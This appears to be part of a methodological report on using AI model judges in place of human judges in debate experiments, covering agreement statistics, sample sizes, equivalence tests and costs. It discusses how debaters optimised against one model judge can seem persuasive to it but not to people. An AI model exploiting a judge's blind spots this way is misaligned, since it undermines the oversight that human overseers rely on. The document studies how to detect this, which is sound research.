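The first row shows the agreement that Zhang and colleagues found between their automatic judge and human judges on debates between AI systems. At that level, adding the model's help to ten human verdicts is worth about as much as adding one more human verdict. Agreement must exceed about 85% before the model more than doubles the value of a human verdict.

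The gain is even smaller when the researcher is estimating how accurate people are. Suppose a human is right in 88% of debates, a model is right in 76%, and they agree in 80%. The condition now holds, because 80% is below 88%. The correlation between the human being right and the model being right is 0.37, so each human verdict combined with the model's is worth at most 1.16 human verdicts without the model.

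In Dorner and colleagues' experiments, the gain stayed below two except when leading models judged a much weaker one, Llama-2-7B. Using the judge's probabilities instead of its yes-or-no verdicts raised the gain, but it still stayed below two when the model being judged was about as strong as the judge or stronger. Debate experiments could also use probabilities where the judge reports them.

Dorner and colleagues also point out that the limit can fail when judging is much easier than the task. Debate is supposed to create this situation, since Irving and colleagues argued that judging a debate should be easier than taking part in one. If they are right, a model judge could agree with people often enough to reduce the number of human verdicts needed by more than a factor of two, even when the debaters are stronger than the judge. Researchers would first need human verdicts to show that the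 model agrees that often.

### Judges fitted to people

A model trained on human verdicts might make a better judge B than an off-the-shelf model. Irving and colleagues proposed such a predictor in 2018, but later attempts show that it is hard to build and that researchers can easily test it on the wrong measure.

Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on debates between people. Training it on the correct answers made it about as accurate as Claude 2.1, which had not been trained on the debates, but training it to copy the human judges' reasoning made it less accurate. They suggest that deliberation is difficult for models, and that copying human reasoning prevented the model from learning to deliberate well.

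The lower accuracy could have other explanations. Human judges sometimes reasoned their way to the wrong answer, and a model that copied them faithfully would have made the same mistakes. A few hundred examples may also be enough to teach a model the style of human explanations but not how people weigh evidence. The researchers measured only accuracy, so the less accurate version may still have predicted human verdicts better.

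On debates that people get wrong, training a model judge on correct answers rewards a different verdict than training it on human verdicts. In a related experiment, Khan and colleagues put solved examples in the judge's instructions, all taken from debates that human judges had got wrong. Up to four of these worked as well as ordinary examples, but with more, GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy declined. If the researchers had wanted a stand-in for people, they would have had to label these examples with the incorrect human verdicts instead.

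A fitted judge also has to work on debaters it hasn't seen. The judge that Arnesen and colleagues trained on human verdicts accepted only 36% of answers from a new kind of consultant that was right half the time. Testing a fitted judge on randomly chosen transcripts from the same debaters would miss such a failure. Holding out all of one debater's transcripts for testing is a harder test, and closer to how developers would use the judge.

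Personas are an alternative that needs no training. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, they made GPT-4o more accurate but did not make it agree more often with the people it was imitating.

If a fitted judge does predict people well, developers who want to use it as B have to keep it out of training and argument selection. Otherwise it takes the place of A and can no longer serve as an outside check.

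### What would validate the substitute

To trust a test that uses a second model judge, B, in place of people, researchers would need to show that debaters who lose more with B also lose more with people. High agreement between B and the first model judge, A, can't show this, and neither can high agreement between B and people on ordinary debates, because the test is meant for debaters that have adapted to A.

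The study would measure how much each debater's win rate against a fixed opponent rose during development, as judged by A, by B and by people on the same transcripts. The cross-model loss is the gain under A minus the gain under B, and the human loss is the gain under A minus the gain under human judges. If the cross-model loss predicts the human loss across many debaters, developers can use B between human checks.

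This calculation would make the two losses correlate even if B were useless, because both include the gain under A. If chance inflates that gain by four points, both losses grow by four. Researchers can avoid this by calculating the two losses from separate transcripts. They can also predict the human gain directly from the gains under A and B, and check whether adding B improves the prediction.

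The number of debaters matters more here than the number of transcripts per debater. With ten debaters and no real relationship, a correlation stronger than 0.63 in either direction occurs 5% of the time. With 20 debaters, that threshold falls to 0.44. Khan and colleagues tested only three of their tournament debaters with human judges, so their results can suggest but not establish a relationship.

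The debaters also have to be varied, because ten versions of one model, all selected by the same judge, might share a single trick and would then count as little more than one case. A convincing study would include several base models and both mild and strong optimisation against A. It would also include some debaters that A rates as more persuasive than people do, because otherwise there is no failure for B to predict.

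An overall correlation could still hide the most dangerous cases, in which B reports no loss and people do. Researchers should count these separately. If 30 debaters pass the test with B and people find six of them much less persuasive than A did, a debater that passes has a one-in-five risk of being such a case, however strong the correlation is across the rest. Researchers have to measure that risk again when developers replace A or B, since newer models may share more weaknesses.

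## What would a sound test look like, and how many human verdicts does it need?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model judge can replace human judges in comparing three debaters on questions about hidden stories. A reasonable study would use 150 questions, 300 debates and at least 600 human verdicts.

### Debaters and transcripts

The three debaters that Khan and colleagues put before human judges are a convenient starting point because they differ in strength. Based on the model judges' ratings, the strongest should beat the middle one in 59% of debates and the weakest in 76%, and the middle one should beat the weakest in 69%. In the new study, the debaters argue against each other instead of against copies of themselves.

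Each question produces two debates, and the debaters swap answers between them. The closest match needs the most votes, so it gets 90 questions, and the other two get 30 each. QuALITY can supply these questions, since Khan and colleagues found 200 usable with people. The remaining 50 can be used for practice.

The researchers generate every debate once, save the text with its quote markings, and give that text to every judge. A coin toss for each transcript decides which answer comes first, and all the judges read it in that order. If the order varied between people, the model would have to be compared with each person in the order that person read. A position bias shared by people and the model would then raise human–model agreement but not human–human agreement. The models also read the reversed order, but only to measure their position bias. Khan and colleagues kept the letters A and B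 and the opponent's name out of their debaters' instructions so that the answers could be reordered without rewriting the transcript.

Tossing the coin separately for each case is better than giving every judge an equal number of each kind. A judge who knew that exactly half the consultants were wrong, and had just believed several in a row, would have reason to doubt the next one. Khan and colleagues chose the consultant's side by separate tosses.

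### Judges and the analysis plan

If twenty people each read 30 transcripts, every transcript gets two verdicts. Nobody reads both debates on the same question. Khan and colleagues assigned questions with a Latin square, a rotation in which different judges see the same question under different protocols. A similar rotation would keep one match from getting all the lenient judges.

Carro and colleagues instead gave each person only one debate, so nothing a judge learned from one debate could affect the next. This design would require 600 people here, none of them practised. It makes sense if the verdicts that matter will come from the general public, but less so if they will come from trained staff.

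If developers plan to use the model's confidence as a training reward, the human judges should state a probability as well as a verdict, and they may need help doing so. Khan and colleagues first showed trainees a score that rewarded accurate probabilities, but many of them concluded that the best strategy was always to claim maximum confidence. The researchers then replaced the score with a calibration game, which took judges one to two paid hours.

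At least three models from different developers, none related to the debaters, then judge all 300 transcripts. Before they receive the first human verdict, the researchers write down the main candidate model, its exact instructions, the main agreement statistic, the margin for success and how they will treat unreadable answers.

Results from Omar and colleagues show why the instructions have to be on that list. With a standard prompt, models passed the researchers' replacement test in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Counting each model's best result from up to five prompting methods raised the number to 95. Some prompts may really be better, but trying several also gives a model more chances to pass by luck.

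### How many votes a win rate needs

To show that a debater's true win rate *p* differs from 50%, a study needs about

*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

independent votes. The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| True win rate | Elo lead | Human votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 35 | 780 |
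| 59% | 63 | 240 |
| 69% | 139 | 52 |
| 76% | 200 | 27 |

The formula is an approximation, and an exact test of the 59% win rate needs about 250 votes. The study collects 360 votes on that match and 120 on each of the others.

These votes aren't independent. Two people who read the same transcript usually agree, so the second vote adds less information than the first. Having the debaters swap answers offsets this, because an answer that is easy to defend helps each debater once. For evenly matched debaters, with judges who are right 80% of the time and agree with each other on 80% of transcripts, the two effects roughly cancel. The variance of the win rate is 0.88 times what it would be with independent votes, so 360 votes are enough.

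People may see a smaller gap between the two weaker debaters than models do, as Khan and colleagues' human trial suggested. If human judges split their 120 votes evenly, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. That result would rule out the models' 69% as the human rate, but it would not show that the debaters are equal.

### Verdicts on the same question

The margin of error for agreement follows from a similar calculation. If a human and a model agree on 80% of 300 independent transcripts, the 95% interval is

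80% ± 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 300) = 80% ± 4.5 points.

If each judge picks the two sides equally often, the same result corresponds to a Cohen's kappa of 0.60 ± 0.09. Halving that margin would take 1,200 transcripts.

However, some questions are harder than others, and most people may get the same ones wrong. A second verdict on a question therefore provides less new information than a verdict on a new question. If *m* is the number of verdicts per question and *r* is the correlation between verdicts on the same question, *n* verdicts are worth about

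*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In their main trial, Khan and colleagues collected 953 judgements on 47 questions, or about 20 per question. If *r* is 0.2, an assumed value, the 953 judgements are worth only about 200. At 0.05 they would be worth about 485.

With 47 questions and a correlation of 0.2 between verdicts on the same question, adding people can never provide more information than 47 / 0.2 = 235 independent verdicts would. Researchers who can collect more verdicts should therefore spread them over more questions.

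The loss is smaller when a study compares two conditions on the same questions, because a hard question tends to lower accuracy in both. The loss also likely varies by protocol. Khan and colleagues found that human performance varied less from question to question in debate than in consultancy, so a correlation estimated from debates may be too low for consultancies.

Questions can also be related. Carro and colleagues' 100 pairs of statements cover ten topics, and someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed will probably get several questions about them wrong. Each person in that study read only one debate, but verdicts on the same topic may still be correlated.

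In the worked study, each question has two transcripts. With a correlation of 0.2 between them, the 300 transcripts provide as much information as 250 independent ones, and the margin of error for agreement grows from 4.5 to about 5 percentage points.

Once researchers have the data, they can estimate uncertainty with a bootstrap, which resamples the results, instead of guessing the correlation. They draw 150 questions at random from the original 150, allowing repeats, and keep every transcript and verdict that belongs to each question drawn. They then recalculate the agreement and repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the agreement values is the interval. Resampling single verdicts instead would treat them as independent and make the interval too narrow. To generalise beyond these 20 judges, the researchers also have to resample the judges.

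### Testing for equivalence

A small study may find no significant difference between human–model and human–human agreement only because it has too little data. An equivalence test instead requires evidence that the difference is small. The researchers choose a margin in advance, and the model passes only if the whole confidence interval for the difference lies inside it.

With two human verdicts and one model verdict, every transcript falls into one of three groups. Suppose people agree with each other on 82% of transcripts and the model agrees with a person on 80%.

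| Verdicts on a transcript | Share of transcripts | Human–model minus human–human agreement |
|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 71% | 0 |
| The people agree, the model differs | 11% | −1 |
| The people disagree | 18% | +0.5 |

In the last row, the two people disagree, so the model must match exactly one of them. Its agreement is therefore one half, while theirs is zero. The average difference is −0.11 + 0.09 = −0.02, or −2 points. After allowing for two transcripts per question, the 95% interval runs from about −6.9 to +2.9 points. The model passes if the margin is 10 points but fails if it is 5.

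The margin largely determines how big the study has to be. If the true difference is −2 points, about 230 transcripts give the model an 80% chance of passing with a 10-point margin. A 5-point margin requires about 1,600 transcripts on 800 questions, with 3,200 human verdicts. Generating more debates on QuALITY's 200 usable questions wouldn't be enough, because at a correlation of 0.2 they can never provide more information than 1,000 independent transcripts, and the 5-point margin requires about 1,350.

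Under a two-sided margin, a model also fails if it agrees with people much more than they agree with each other. Omar and colleagues consider that the wrong result when the aim is to replace a person, and they test only whether agreement falls too far. In 49 of the 71 cases where a model passed, replacing a human with the model raised agreement within the group. A two-sided test is better when the model should reproduce people's differences as well as their shared opinion.

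The replacement tests of Omar and colleagues and of Calderon and colleagues both need at least three people, so two verdicts per transcript are too few. A third verdict on one transcript per question would add 150 verdicts and make Omar and colleagues' test possible. In their simulations with four answer options, a model that was better than the humans passed the test 88% of the time with 100 items and 94% with 150. Tasks with two options need more items, so 150 debates may be slightly too few.

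### An equivalence test on parliamentary speeches

Liu (2026) ran such a test in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Two people and a group of four models rated 200 excerpts from UK House of Commons debates on how well speakers justified their positions, how they referred to social groups, and whether they engaged with counterarguments. Each model scored every excerpt five times on each scale, and Liu combined the scores by taking medians.

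The models passed if the interval for the difference lay within 0.10 of the human baseline on Gwet's AC1. The comparison used the lead human coder, Liu.

| Scale | Human–human AC1 | Models with lead coder | Difference (95% interval) | Models with second coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification | 0.78 | 0.74 | −0.04 (−0.070 to −0.005) | 0.87 |
| Respect for groups | 0.94 | 0.89 | −0.05 (−0.080 to −0.025) | 0.93 |
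| Counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.064 to 0.058) | 0.76 |

The models passed on all three scales, but the result for counterarguments means little because the human baseline was weak. The lead coder gave the top score to 47.5% of excerpts, and the second coder to 1%. Liu attributes the gap to unclear wording in the coding instructions and advises against using the models alone on that scale.

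The last column also shows that the conclusion is fragile, because it depends on which of the two people serves as the reference. If Liu had compared the models with the second coder, the difference on counterarguments would have been 0.28, far outside the margin. The models would have failed because the test was two-sided, since Liu regarded excessive agreement as a warning sign too. Averaging over both people, as in the worked study, avoids having to choose between them, and adding more judges would make the baseline less dependent on any one person.

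The fixed margin was also lenient where people agreed most. On respect for groups, it would have allowed agreement to drop from 0.94 to 0.84, even though disagreement would have risen from 0.06 to 0.16. A margin proportional to human disagreement, like the one in Omar and colleagues' test, avoids this.

Before the coding began, Liu published a time-stamped analysis plan with weighted kappa as the main statistic and AC1 as a safeguard for lopsided data. Because the scores were very lopsided, Liu then made AC1 the main statistic. Liu had a good reason for the change and disclosed it in the thesis, but it affects how the results look. Kappa between the two people was only 0.12, 0.25 and 0.05 on the three scales. A stricter plan would have specified how lopsided the scores had to be for AC1 to replace kappa.

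### What human verdicts cost

Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements in over 1,000 hours. At $35 an hour, each judgement cost at least $5.40. At the same pace and pay, the worked study's 600 verdicts would take about 93 hours and cost $3,240. Adding the 150 third verdicts would raise the cost to about $4,050.

A usable judgement costs much more than the price per judgement suggests. Only 953 of the 6,476 judgements came from the main trial. Another 2,362 came from seven preliminary trials, which tested new instructions and argument lengths, among other things. Dividing the whole wage bill of at least $35,000 by the 953 main-trial judgements gives about $37 each.

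Training judges can also cost more than collecting the study's verdicts. The practice and selection rounds that Khan and colleagues ran took 1,440 judgements. At $5.40 each, that is about $7,800, nearly twice the cost of the worked study's 750 verdicts. Recruitment platform fees and the cost of running the models are extra. A group that already has trained judges can therefore run a second study much more cheaply than the first.

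### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose the developer later has 3,000 new transcripts but can pay for only 300 human verdicts. Three models judge every transcript. They are unanimous on 2,400 and split two to one on 600.

Sending people only the splits would miss the errors that the models share. Suppose people agree with the main model on 88% of the unanimous transcripts and 50% of the splits. Overall agreement is then 0.8 × 88% + 0.2 × 50% = 80.4%. The model differs from people on 288 unanimous transcripts and 300 splits, so almost half of the disagreements are in the unanimous transcripts.

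People should therefore judge a random sample from each group. If they judge 150 from each, the simple average of the results is 69%, which is much too low because the splits are overrepresented. Weighting each verdict by the number of transcripts it represents corrects this. A unanimous transcript had a 150-in-2,400 chance of selection, so its verdict counts 16 times. A split had a 150-in-600 chance, so its verdict counts four times. The weighted average is 80.4% again.

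| Unanimous and split transcripts judged | Unweighted agreement | Margin after weighting, all transcripts | Margin, splits only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 240 and 60 | 80.4% | ±4.1 points | ±12.7 points |
| 220 and 80 | 77.9% | ±4.1 points | ±11.0 points |
| 150 and 150 | 69.0% | ±4.5 points | ±8.0 points |

The margins assume that transcripts are independent, so they would be wider if many transcripts shared a question. Judging extra splits barely improves the overall estimate, and judging too many makes it worse. This fits the limit on how much model verdicts can reduce the number of human verdicts needed.

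Extra splits are much more useful for choosing between models. On unanimous transcripts, the three models either all match the human verdict or all miss it, so only the splits can show which model is closest to people. If one model matches the human verdict on 60% of the splits and another on 45%, their overall agreement differs by 3 points (0.2 × 15), because splits make up 20% of transcripts. A developer still choosing a model should move towards the last row, while one who has already chosen should stay close to the first row's 240 unanimous transcripts and 60 splits.

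The models' stated confidence is a less reliable way to decide which transcripts people should see. Khan and colleagues found cases in which GPT-4-Turbo reversed its verdict when the answers were swapped and was still more than 98% confident. Whatever rule the developer uses, every transcript needs a known, nonzero chance of selection. If people never see some kind of transcript, no weighting can recover how they would have judged it.
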